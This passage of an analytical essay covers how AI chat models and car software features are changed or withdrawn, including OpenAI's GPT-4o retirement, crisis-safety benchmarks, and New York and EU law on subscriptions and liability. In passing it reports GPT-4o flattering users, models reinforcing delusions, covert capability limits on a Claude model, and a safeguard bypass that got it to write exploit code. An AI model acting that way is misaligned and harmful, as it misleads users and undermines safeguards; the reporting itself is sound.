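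It is hard to tell how common this distress was, because the posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts and people who post under a protest hashtag are writing for an audience. The posts do show that some users had come to depend on GPT-4o for comfort and that they had no warning of its removal.

OpenAI changed the restored service again in September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch models mid-conversation when the topic became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI had announced the plan on 2 September. The safeguard makes sense because a person in distress may need a more careful model, but it also meant that users who had paid to keep GPT-4o could lose it when they most wanted it.

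On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that its successors had gained the warmth and creativity people had asked for. But Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out that only paying subscribers could choose a model, so if the percentage is of all users, it counts many who could not have chosen GPT-4o. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users the previous October, so 0.1% may have meant several hundred thousand people.

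The protest was larger than in August. Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and daily posts peaked around the retirement. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship with it and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent replacement. Wu used another AI model to sort the posts, so these shares are approximate.

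OpenAI had said that feedback from GPT-4o users shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after it retired GPT-4o. Anyone who had followed OpenAI's advice and moved to GPT-5.1 had to switch again within a month.

### Did the newer models behave more safely?

The protesters were probably defending a model that was worse for a person in crisis. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran three OpenAI models five times each through 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. An automated scorer rated the 2,100 replies out of ten.

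GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini scored almost the same on empathy, at 8.73 and 8.83. The average score for detecting a crisis rose from 8.41 with GPT-4o to 9.20 with GPT-5-mini. The gap was much larger in a conversation with a child who was self-harming, where GPT-4o scored 3.6 in the early turns and GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But the average score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28, because GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. In the panic attack conversation, that score fell by two points.

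*DelusionEval* (2026) measured how often models discourage a user from violence or self-harm, using excerpts from people's conversations with chatbots. These are its results for four OpenAI models, in order of release:

| Model | Discouraged violence | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.7% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.0% | 70.0% |

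GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o, but GPT-4.1, released almost a year after GPT-4o, did worse. A customer can't assume a newer model is safer in every respect.

If GPT-4o handled crises badly, OpenAI had a good reason to move people off it. OpenAI didn't give that reason in its January notice, though it had earlier listed less "emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements. Safety is also a poor reason to remove a model overnight, as OpenAI did in August, because the users it most needed to protect were the most likely to be hurt by losing the model suddenly.

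#### One name, different behaviour

A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested ChatGPT models in October 2025 in 20-turn conversations with a simulated user who held conspiracy theories or showed signs of psychosis or mania. They counted harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. They compared the results with those of a benchmark that had used the same opening prompts in August.

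In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour when tested through the API. By October it showed about ten times as much helpful behaviour as harmful, although the API name, gpt-5-chat-latest, had not changed. Different teams ran the two sets of tests, which covered only 14 opening prompts, but GPT-4o's results were about the same both times, so a difference in method probably doesn't explain the reversal.

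The change was an improvement, though it could as easily have made things worse, and it put the August results out of date within two months. API tests may also not reflect how the ChatGPT app behaves. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API, although OpenAI presents the two as closely matched.

#### The 2023 study and its weaknesses

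*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. Over those three months GPT-4 became more cautious, going from answering 21% of the questions to 5%, while GPT-3.5 became slightly less so, going from 2% to 8%. With a well-known trick for getting round the safeguards, GPT-4 answered 78% in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 still answered 96% in June.

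The study's best-known results, from tests of mathematics and programming, are easier to misread. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, but most of the June failures occurred only because the model had added formatting marks around the code. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% of the June programs worked. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The June version had stopped working through the steps it was asked to show, and it called nearly every number composite, which was correct for half of them.

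Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, makes a different criticism, which also applies to Kirgis and colleagues. None of these studies reports the smallest change it could reliably detect. Models answer differently each time, so even two tests of an unchanged model won't match exactly. Chen and colleagues measured this variation in one case. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June, while two runs of the same version disagreed on 2.8% or 7.0%. Kaplan calls that the closest earlier work came to a proper baseline.

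Kaplan trained two small open-weight models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested how they behaved on other subjects. One of the models can reason step by step before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan caused this damage deliberately, so the result doesn't show that any provider's update has done the same. But providers and business customers often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, and a model that passed its safety tests with reasoning on could behave worse after such a change, even without retraining.

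### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Only selected organisations received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. On 10 June, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage", Anthropic dropped hidden limits on what Fable 5 would do, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

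At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order from the US Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

Anthropic told customers about the order the same day and apologized in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that other Claude models were unaffected, but it couldn't say when the two suspended models would return. It also couldn't fully explain the suspension, because the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

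Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day, after a suspension of 19 days by the count in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026).

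Most customers lost less than GPT-4o's users had, because they had only had access to Fable 5 for three days, too short a time to build much around it, and could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. But the organisations using Mythos 5 to find and fix security holes lost a protective tool for at least two weeks.

The returning Fable 5 was also more restricted. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after a short period they would have to buy credits to use it.

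Telling users when a fallback model takes over is a better design than a hidden limit or an unannounced switch mid-conversation, because they know which model is answering and can judge the answer accordingly.

A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check the nationality of people who use AI systems. A company with such controls might have kept some of its users working, if Anthropic could also separate users by nationality.

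### What providers promise about notice

EU consumer law sets conditions for changing a paid digital service, but American users mostly depend on what the provider chooses to promise. The notice they got has varied widely:

| Change | Notice | Alternative at the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | None | None until OpenAI restored the old version |
| GPT-4o removed from ChatGPT, August 2025 | Same day | GPT-5, then GPT-4o again for paying users |
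| GPT-4o retired from ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days | Newer models, or older GPT-4o versions through the API |
| GPT-5 retired from ChatGPT, February 2026 | About three months | Newer models |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn, June 2026 | Same day, by government order | Older Claude models |

OpenAI gave users of GPT-5 three months' notice, but it gave users of GPT-4o, the model with by far the strongest record of user attachment, only about two weeks. OpenAI may have thought the August dispute had already warned them. But it had restored the model after that dispute, so they had some reason to think it would stay.

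OpenAI promises some customers longer access to older models. Its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets those workspaces keep using selected older models for a limited transition period. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that developers kept API access to GPT-4o after it left ChatGPT. Four days later, however, OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version closest to the one in the app.

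A company that uses a model has staff who can test its successor before the switch. Someone who talks to ChatGPT about wanting to die can't do that, and gets the least notice and no transition period. OpenAI could have offered individual subscribers the Enterprise setting for a few months. It could also have kept routing conversations about self-harm to a safer model during that time, as it was already doing in September 2025, so a longer transition need not have left people with weaker safeguards.

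## New York's 2026 law on vehicle subscriptions

On 23 November 2026, New York governor Kathy Hochul signed a bill that will stop carmakers and dealers from charging monthly for some functions already built into a car. The bill defines features to include safety functions as well as comforts such as heated seats, but it exempts most of the safety functions that people argue about.

### The two tests

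The law adds section 198-d to New York's General Business Law. According to *New York bars subscription fees for some built-in car features* (2026), a local news report based on the enacted text, carmakers and dealers may not offer a subscription for a feature that uses hardware already in the car when the customer bought or leased it. The ban applies only if the feature, once activated, works without continuing cost to, or support from, the carmaker, the dealer or an outside provider.

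The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9348A* (2026) defines a feature as "any convenience or safety function included on the motor vehicle" that sellers typically offer as an upgrade. Automatic emergency braking usually comes as standard, so a carmaker that began charging a subscription for it could argue that it isn't a "feature" under this definition.

Under the same definitions, a subscription involves a recurring payment, such as a weekly, monthly or annual fee. Loan and lease instalments don't count. Neither does a single payment, so a carmaker can still leave a function switched off and charge once to turn it on, as BMW did with the CAR magazine writer's high-beam assistant. For a safety function, a permanent purchase is better than a monthly fee because the function can't lapse, but drivers who don't buy it still won't have it.

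The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), as Senator James Skoufis introduced it in March, applies its ban to subscription offers and does not require a seller to keep a function working. Tesla removed Enhanced Autopilot from Alec's used Model S and told him he could buy it again. A rule against offering subscriptions would not have helped him.

The March version also has no exception for cars already on the road. Its definition of a consumer covers anyone who buys or leases a car other than to resell it, so a carmaker would probably break the law if it offered the owner of a 2024 model a monthly plan for heated seats in March 2027. Whether a carmaker can charge a customer who already pays monthly for a renewal is less clear.

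### What the law exempts

The exemptions cover navigation updates, infotainment, satellite radio, in-car Wi-Fi, telematics, roadside assistance and connected services that need a mobile or data network to keep working. They also cover driver assistance and automation that depend on software.

Most of these would have failed the second test anyway. Satellite radio needs a broadcaster, and roadside assistance needs somebody to drive out to the car. Naming them mainly avoids disputes over whether they pass. But some driver-assistance systems run entirely on the car's own cameras and computer and could pass both tests, so exempting driver assistance narrows the law much more than the other exemptions do. The words "software-dependent" hardly limit this exemption, since modern driver assistance nearly always runs on software.

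A separate clause lets carmakers keep sending updates but bars them from charging for one that repairs a safety defect if federal law already requires a free repair. This adds little protection, since Tesla could not have charged for its Autopilot recall update even without the clause.

That clause is also carelessly drafted. Both the March version and an earlier bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), cite section 573.6 of Title 49 of the United States Code. That section is actually in the Code of Federal Regulations and covers the defect reports that carmakers send to NHTSA. A court would probably understand what the legislators meant.

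### Four functions under the law

The results for four functions that carmakers have charged for are:

| Function | Hardware already in the car | Works without the seller | Exempt | Monthly fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated seats | Yes | Yes | No | Banned |
| Adaptive headlights | Yes | Yes | Disputable | Unclear |
| Crash notification | Yes | No | Yes, as telematics and as a connected service | Allowed |
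| Lane centering | Yes | Some systems | Yes, as driver assistance | Allowed |

#### Heated seats

Heating features are the easy case. According to TechSpot's *New York is ending car features locked behind subscriptions* (2026), the heating elements, wiring and controls are installed at the factory, and running them costs the carmaker nothing after the sale.

A carmaker might let owners heat the seats from a phone app and then call the whole function a connected service. Padeanu, in *New York Bans Car Subscriptions For Features Your Car Already Has*, expects companies to try such arguments. The argument should fail for the seat heating itself, which still works from a button in the car, but the carmaker could probably charge for the app.

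The law may change little here in practice. BMW, the best-known example, dropped its $18-a-month heated-seat subscription after a public backlash, according to *NYS law restricts subscription fees for built-in car features* (Hooke, 2026).

#### Adaptive headlights

Audi's Matrix LED headlights on the e-tron are much harder to classify. They seem to pass both tests, since the lamps are in the car, Audi offers the better version as an upgrade, and the lights don't need a server to dim around other traffic. But Audi could call them driver assistance that depends on software, and BMW already lists its high-beam assistant under "Driving assist & Safety" in South Africa.

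The March version doesn't define driver assistance. If the term covers everything that uses a camera and software, the ban will apply to hardly any safety function, and legislators would have had little reason to include "safety" in the definition. Courts tend to avoid readings that make a word redundant. A narrower reading would exempt only systems that steer, brake or accelerate, so the ban would still cover headlights and probably blind spot warnings.

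The narrower reading seems better, but a carmaker could reasonably argue against it, because the industry ordinarily uses "driver assistance" to include warnings and automatic high beams. Better headlights are linked to fewer night-time crashes, so of the four functions, headlights are where the law could do most for safety. Whether it does depends on the meaning of "driver assistance", which the bill left open.

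#### Crash notification

Crash notification needs a mobile network and often a call centre, so it fails the second test and also falls under two exemptions. Nissan and the other brands that charge for it could keep doing so in New York.

There is a sensible reason for the exemption, since somebody has to pay for the data connection. But it lets the carmaker charge any price for a function that needs one, regardless of what the connection costs.

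Vehicle location also counts as telematics. A New York sheriff looking for a stolen car with a child inside would depend on the company's emergency procedure, as the deputies in Illinois did. The March version has no emergency exception requiring a company to release the location before asking for payment.

#### Lane centering

Stumpf points out in *New York Says 'Enough Is Enough' To In-Car Subscriptions* that Tesla can keep charging for Full Self-Driving. He finds fees for driver assistance more defensible than fees for heated seats because companies are still developing driver-assistance systems and improving them with over-the-air updates.

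That is a fair defence of Full Self-Driving, but a weaker one for basic Autosteer. Tesla left Autosteer on in cars it had already sold and charges their owners no monthly fee for it, so the function evidently doesn't need a fee to keep running. Without the exemption, a New York buyer might have had a good argument that Tesla couldn't put Autosteer behind a $99 subscription. GM's Super Cruise needs new maps and a live data link, so GM could charge for it even without the exemption.

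Crash data show no clear benefit from lane centering, so the exemption probably hurts New Yorkers financially more than it reduces their safety. That conclusion would not hold if the state read the exemption to include headlights.

### The hands-free driving that dropped out

Skoufis and Assemblymember William Magnarelli, who sponsored the bill, cited heated seats, entertainment options, enhanced navigation and hands-free driving as examples of the practice they wanted to stop. Hochul's announcement used the same examples. But the law exempts infotainment, navigation updates and driver automation, so heated seats are the only example it clearly covers. Ford can keep charging for BlueCruise, its hands-free driving subscription.

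The bill's history suggests how this happened. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A9062B*, a version from the 2023–24 session, gave "heated seats or driver assistance" as examples in its definition of a feature. By January 2025 driver assistance had moved to the list of exemptions. The sponsors seem to have changed the text but kept their old examples. Carmakers had an interest in the change, though that doesn't prove they asked for it.

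Hooke reports that the announcement also describes a ban on "post-purchase fees" that binds third-party service providers as well. But the law's definitions cover only recurring payments, and the March version binds only carmakers, dealers and their agents. Stumpf wondered whether the law would affect Tesla's Acceleration Boost, which makes a car faster for $2,000. It shouldn't, because buyers pay for it only once.

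### Why Hochul vetoed the same terms in 2025

The legislature had passed almost the same bill a year earlier. Plural Policy's *S 5708* (2025) records that the Senate passed it on 11 June 2025, the Assembly passed it on 16 June, and Hochul vetoed it on 5 December. Only two legislators had voted against it, according to New York Focus' *Here’s Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025). Hochul wrote in her veto message that the bill "limits consumer choices and may increase the costs of new vehicles".

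Both objections have some merit. Someone who leases a car for three years might rather pay for heated seats in the winter months than buy a permanent upgrade for a car they have to give back. And carmakers that lose monthly income may well raise their prices, much as Tesla did when it made Autopilot standard in 2019.

The 2026 bill did not address either objection. The March version repeated the tests, exemptions and penalty of the 2025 bill word for word, and added only a provision letting the attorney general write rules to enforce the law. FastDemocracy's *A 10411* (2026) shows that the Assembly amended its version on 14 April and passed it on 19 May. The Senate passed it on 4 June, by 57 votes to 3. In the enacted text, the Department of State writes the rules instead of the attorney general.

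Hochul signed the bill and condemned the subscriptions as a "deceptive business model". Her announcement presented the law as protection "amid rising consumer prices", although a year earlier she had warned that the same terms might make new cars more expensive. It isn't clear what changed her mind. The new rule-making clause may have helped, because it lets her administration decide how far the law reaches. The governor appoints the head of the Department of State, while New Yorkers elect the attorney general separately.

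### The penalty and the starting date

A company that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $250 "per point of sale for each violation". As Padeanu notes, the bill doesn't define a point of sale or explain how to count violations.

If a carmaker sold monthly seat heating to 10,000 New Yorkers through its online shop, the penalty could reach $2.5 million if each customer counts separately, or could be $250 if the shop is one point of sale and the offer is one violation. At BMW's old price of $18 a month, the carmaker would earn back $250 from a single customer in 14 months. The Department of State will have to choose between these ways of counting when it writes its rules. The March version doesn't entitle customers to a refund of fees they have already paid.

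Roland Rust, who directs a research centre on service at the University of Maryland's business school, told Hooke that the number of companies moving to subscriptions could make the law hard to enforce. He also expects many fees to be exempt, because most car subscriptions are based on software and the law does not apply to services that rely on mobile data.

Under the enacted text, the law takes effect 90 days after signing, on 21 February 2027. Hochul's announcement gave the date as 27 February, and several news outlets repeated it. News 12 Westchester's *New York bans fees for built-in car features* (2026) described that date as 90 days after signing, but it is 96 days after. The statute overrides a press release, so carmakers should work to the earlier date.

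### Carmakers and other states

In 2021, GM expected subscriptions to bring in as much as $25 billion a year by 2030. New York's law hardly threatens that plan because GM's best-known subscriptions, OnStar and Super Cruise, are exempt.

Carmakers disagree about in-car subscriptions. Padeanu links to earlier Motor1 articles in which BMW argues that they make sense and Volvo criticises them, saying "you shouldn't nickel-and-dime customers".

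The day after Hochul signed the law, Padeanu wrote that it was unclear whether other states would follow. A state that copied the law could drop the exemption for driver assistance without forcing carmakers to run these systems at a loss. Under the second test, carmakers could still charge for any system that needs updated maps, a live connection or regular support. The ban would then apply to the systems that need nothing more from the seller.

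## European rules on updates, support and liability

Unlike New York's law, the main EU rules do not restrict what a carmaker may charge for by the month. They deal mostly with the time after the sale, and none requires a company to keep an optional function running for a customer who has stopped paying. They do help customers when, for instance, a function stops without warning or a company changes a service that the customer is still paying for.

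In a hypothetical case, a woman in France buys a new car from a dealer in June 2027. The car was built that spring and comes with a free year of lane centering, which the carmaker advertises as a safety function. When the year ends, she subscribes through the carmaker's app. Her bank card expires in November 2028, the payment fails and the function stops. Two weeks later her car drifts off a motorway at night and she breaks her pelvis.

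### Functions a car must have

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the EU, a national authority has to approve it. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) lists the safety equipment that approval requires. Cars and vans need automatic emergency braking and emergency lane-keeping, which helps the driver when the vehicle is leaving its lane and might hit something. They also need speed assistance that alerts the driver to the limit, warnings for drowsiness and distraction, reversing detection and an event data recorder. According to the Irish Road Safety Authority's *General Safety Regulation (GSR2)*, newly manufactured vehicles had to have the new features from 7 July 2024.

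European rules let only the driver switch off emergency braking or emergency lane-keeping. The driver must switch them off one at a time, through a series of actions, and both must come back on the next time the car starts. A carmaker therefore can't tie either of them to a subscription. American drivers won't get a similar protection for emergency braking until at least 2029.

Lane centering, adaptive cruise control and automatic high beams are not on the European list of required equipment, so the carmaker in the example did not break an equipment rule by switching off lane centering. Emergency lane-keeping should still have been working when the car left the road. If the lapse had also disabled it, the driver would have a much stronger case.

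### Updates to an approved car

An authority approves a car as the maker presents it, but the maker can change the software later. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers those changes. It comes from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts talks on shared vehicle rules, which the EU and many countries outside it apply. Zastrow (2021), presenting for Stellantis, described the aim as making sure that a car's software complies with its approval and continues to do so.

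For each update, the carmaker must record the update's purpose, the approved systems it may affect, whether the car still meets the requirements for those systems, and whether the company asked for a new approval. Before an over-the-air update, the driver must be able to find out what it is for, how it changes the car's functions, how long it takes and what won't work in the meantime. Afterwards, the driver must be able to find out whether it succeeded.

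The regulation requires carmakers to tell users about an update but not to get their consent, whereas China's standard requires the user to confirm it first. A European carmaker could remove an optional function as long as it announced the change and the car still met its type approval. Under the regulation, an owner like Alec, whose Tesla lost its features in an update nobody told him about, would at least have had some warning.

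It is less clear whether a lapsed subscription counts as an update. The regulation's definition includes changes to configuration parameters, so it arguably covers a command from the carmaker's server that turns off lane centering. It probably doesn't cover a subscription that expires by the car's own clock, because nobody sends the car anything. The driver loses the same function either way, so a good rule would treat the two cases alike.

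A 2026 proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, would align the update provisions for automated lane keeping and for supervised driver assistance with Regulation 156. That should make carmakers' procedures more uniform but would not give drivers a right to keep a function.

### The seller's duty to supply updates

The European Union's sales directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/771* (2019), covers goods that consumers buy from businesses. It has special rules for goods, including modern cars, that need built-in or connected software to perform their functions.

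The seller must tell the buyer about the updates, including security updates, that keep the goods in line with the contract and with what a buyer can reasonably expect, and must supply them. The duty doesn't cover improvements that nobody promised. If the sale includes software supplied once, the duty lasts as long as the buyer may reasonably expect, and the directive sets no number of years. If it includes a continuous digital service, the duty lasts two years, or the length of the contract if that is longer. A buyer who ignores an update can't hold the seller liable for a fault it would have fixed, provided the seller explained the consequences of not installing it.

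The duty to provide updates falls on the seller, usually a dealer who can't write software. Kalamees, in *Goods with Digital Elements And The Seller's Updating Obligation*, asks whether this is a fair balance and stresses the burden on sellers. The arrangement is also awkward for buyers, because the dealer has to get the carmaker to act. Tesla's customers are better placed because they buy directly from the carmaker.

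If goods are faulty, the buyer can ask for a free repair or replacement. If that fails, the buyer can get part of the price back or, unless the fault is minor, cancel the purchase. The directive makes the seller liable for two years, though member states may set longer periods. Since 31 July 2026, a repair has extended the seller's liability once, by 12 months.

In the example, the dealer owes nothing when the free year ends if the contract clearly promised one year. But the carmaker's advertising counts towards what the buyer may reasonably expect, even though the dealer sold the car. If the advertisements presented lane centering as part of the car and didn't mention an end date, she could argue that the car lacks a feature now normal even in cheap models. The dealer can defeat that argument only by showing that it specifically told her about the limit and that she expressly and separately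 accepted it when she bought the car, and a sentence in the general terms would not be enough.

If she wins, she can get lane centering restored or some of her money back, but not compensation for her pelvis injury, because the sales directive leaves damages to national law.

### Changing a service the customer pays for

The driver made a separate contract with the carmaker by subscribing through the app. *Directive (EU) 2019/770* covers contracts for digital services, including in-car subscriptions. The service must match the contract and the customer's reasonable expectations for as long as the contract lasts, and in a dispute the company must prove that the service did so.

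The company may also make changes that aren't needed for this, on these conditions:

- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
- The change costs the customer nothing extra.
- The company informs the customer clearly.
- If the change makes the service more than slightly worse for the customer, the company gives reasonable advance notice in a form the customer can keep. The customer can then cancel free of charge within 30 days of the notice or of the change, whichever is later.

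A customer who cancels gets back any money paid in advance for the remaining period. The customer has no right to cancel if the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost. No contract term can take these rights away. Tesla's American agreement makes features "subject to change", which would not meet the first condition without a valid reason.

European ChatGPT subscribers would have had a good argument under these rules in August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o on the day it announced the change. Same-day notice is hardly "reasonably in advance", and for people who depended on the model the loss was more than minor. But the subscribers wanted the model back, and winning would have given them only the right to cancel and a refund for the rest of the month.

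The directive also covers free services if the company uses the customer's personal data for more than supplying the service or meeting its legal duties. OpenAI trains on free users' conversations unless they opt out, so the directive probably covers those who don't. Users who opt out might lose the protection if OpenAI uses their data only to supply the service and meet its legal duties.

None of this helps the injured driver much, because the carmaker didn't change the service; she accidentally stopped paying for it. The directive sets no minimum warning before a company suspends a service for non-payment, so she has to rely on her contract and French law. A term requiring notice before a suspension, like the one in Tesla's Irish agreement, would matter a great deal to her. If the payment had gone through and the carmaker had cut her off by mistake, she could demand that it restore the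 function at once and reduce the price for the days without it.

The sales directive, rather than this one, covers software that came with the car, including in cases of doubt. It has no equivalent list of conditions for changes. An owner whose car loses range through an update, as happened to some Tesla owners in 2019, therefore has no 30-day right to cancel and would have to show that the car no longer matches what the seller owed her.

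### Security updates and the support period

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) places duties on manufacturers instead of sellers. It covers most hardware and software that connects to another device or a network, including the manufacturer's servers if the product needs them to perform one of its functions.

A manufacturer must set a support period that reflects how long people will probably use the product. The period must be at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The manufacturer must show buyers, at the time of purchase, the month and year in which support ends. During the support period, it must fix security holes without delay. Consumers get the fixes free, even if they have stopped paying for something else, and each fix must stay available for at least ten years.

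Where technically feasible, the manufacturer must also send new security updates separately from updates that change functions, so that customers don't have to give up a safety function to get a security fix. However, a software maker may stop patching an old version if customers can move to the newest one free and without paying to adapt their equipment. If the newest version drops a function they rely on, they must choose between keeping that function and getting security fixes.

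Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report security holes that attackers are exploiting, including those in older products. Its other duties apply from 11 December 2027, and only to products that reach the market, or that the maker substantially modifies, from then on. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

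Vehicles and medical devices that fall under their own EU rules are exempt, so the act does not help the driver in the example. It also would not have helped people with a Second Sight implant, who could have benefited from its requirement that manufacturers warn users before closing down.

The act probably covers the electronic unit in the Klim airbag vest, which connects to a phone. From December 2027, a rider who buys one and later lets the membership lapse would still be entitled to free security fixes but not to a working airbag, because the act covers protection against attackers and doesn't require a company to keep particular functions on.

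### AI systems that change after approval

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for *high-risk* systems, which include AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A provider that substantially modifies such a system must repeat the assessment it passed before the sale. If the system keeps learning after the sale, changes that the provider planned in advance and the first assessment covered don't count as substantial modifications. The FDA's predetermined change control plans take much the same approach.

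These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Cars mostly fall under vehicle law, but the European Commission has to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes technical rules for automated vehicles. Lane centering doesn't make a car automated in this sense, because the driver has to supervise it constantly, so the AI Act doesn't help the injured driver. The Act would probably not have required a new assessment of the April 2025 GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, since a general chat assistant doesn't become high-risk just because people confide in it.

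### Who pays for the injury

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, is the most promising law for compensation. It applies to each individual product that a company first supplies in the EU after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. A car that a dealer received in November 2026 stays under the old rules from 1985, even if a customer buys it the following spring.

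Under the directive, anyone injured by a defective product can claim, whether or not they bought it, and they don't have to prove that the maker was careless. Psychological harm counts if it is medically recognised. A contract can't limit the liability, so Tesla's cap of one monthly payment wouldn't limit an injured European's claim. The directive doesn't cover the defective product itself, so owners can't use it to claim for lost range or a treadmill that won't start.

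Two changes in the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive matter most for products that stay connected to their maker after sale. The first is that software now counts as a product in its own right. The second concerns a maker's defence that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This defence normally lets the maker escape liability, but it no longer applies if the defect comes from something still under the maker's control, including a software update, a connected service the product needs for one of its functions, or the lack of an update necessary for safety. A maker that is able to send updates has control in this sense, even if it never sends one.

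#### The driver's claim

The driver will probably lose. Even though the manufacturer can't use the defence about timing, she still has to show that the car was less safe than she was entitled to expect, and a lapsed subscription isn't in itself a defect. After the payment failed, the car still steered and braked normally and had all the equipment the law requires. If the app and the dashboard showed her that lane centering was off, she had no reason to expect it to keep the car in its lane.

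Her best argument is the advertising, since a court must consider how the company presented the product. A carmaker that sells lane centering as protection against drifting out of the lane can't easily call it a mere convenience in court. But she knew she was renting the function advertised, and I doubt many judges would go further than accepting that it is more than a convenience.

Small changes to the facts would improve her chances considerably:

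| What happened | Likely result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The dashboard still showed lane centering as on | Good chance | She relied on what the car displayed |
| The function stopped without warning while it was steering | Likely to succeed | No driver expects this, and the maker controls the service |
| The lapse also disabled emergency lane-keeping | Likely to succeed | The court presumes a defect if the car breaks a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm |
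| The maker withheld a necessary safety fix from non-subscribers | Likely to succeed | The directive names missing safety updates |
| The maker cut her off by mistake, but told her clearly | Weak for the injury, strong for the fee | She knew she had to steer |

If the driver can prove a defect, it may be easier to prove that the defect caused the crash. The court presumes this link when the harm is typical of the defect, and drifting off the road fits a failure of lane centering. The carmaker could still show that the driver was asleep or speeding, and a court may reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault. The court cannot reduce a passenger's compensation because the driver forgot to pay for the subscription.

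Evidence will often decide such cases. The car's event data recorder stores the state of its safety systems around a crash, but under the vehicle regulation the authorities may receive the data only for accident research. The driver therefore needs the carmaker's records of when the function stopped and what the screen showed. Once the driver's claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to hand over the relevant records, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the car was defective. Confidentiality can limit the order, but a company could not simply redact the account of a crash, as Tesla has done in its public reports to NHTSA.

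#### Other products

A rider hurt in an inactive airbag vest would have a somewhat better claim than the driver, because when a product's very purpose is to prevent harm, a court must take into account its failure to do so. Klim's month of notifications and warning lights would count in the company's favour, and might be enough to defeat the claim.

The claim would be even stronger for a child injured during an outage like the one in 2019, when Dexcom's Follow service stopped sending glucose alerts to parents. Dexcom controlled the service, the parents had paid and nobody warned them. Dexcom could not use its user agreement to avoid liability.

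A directive binds companies only through national law, so if a country misses the December deadline, its courts must interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as possible. Countries may decide, within limits, whether to let a maker defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. Many cars last longer than ten years, and their makers may still be sending them software. If a faulty update disables the emergency braking of a twelve-year-old car, the injured driver can claim under the directive only if an earlier change was substantial enough to start a new ten-year period.

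## Arguments over charging for safety, and the duties proposed

European law mostly doesn't regulate prices, so a carmaker there may rent out any function that the safety rules don't require. Economists' defence of this practice is that selling a product with part of it switched off can attract buyers who couldn't afford the full version, and can even lower the price for everyone else. The defence is weaker for a function that protects strangers, and weaker still once the customer owns the product and can't easily switch to another.

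### How switching off a function can lower prices

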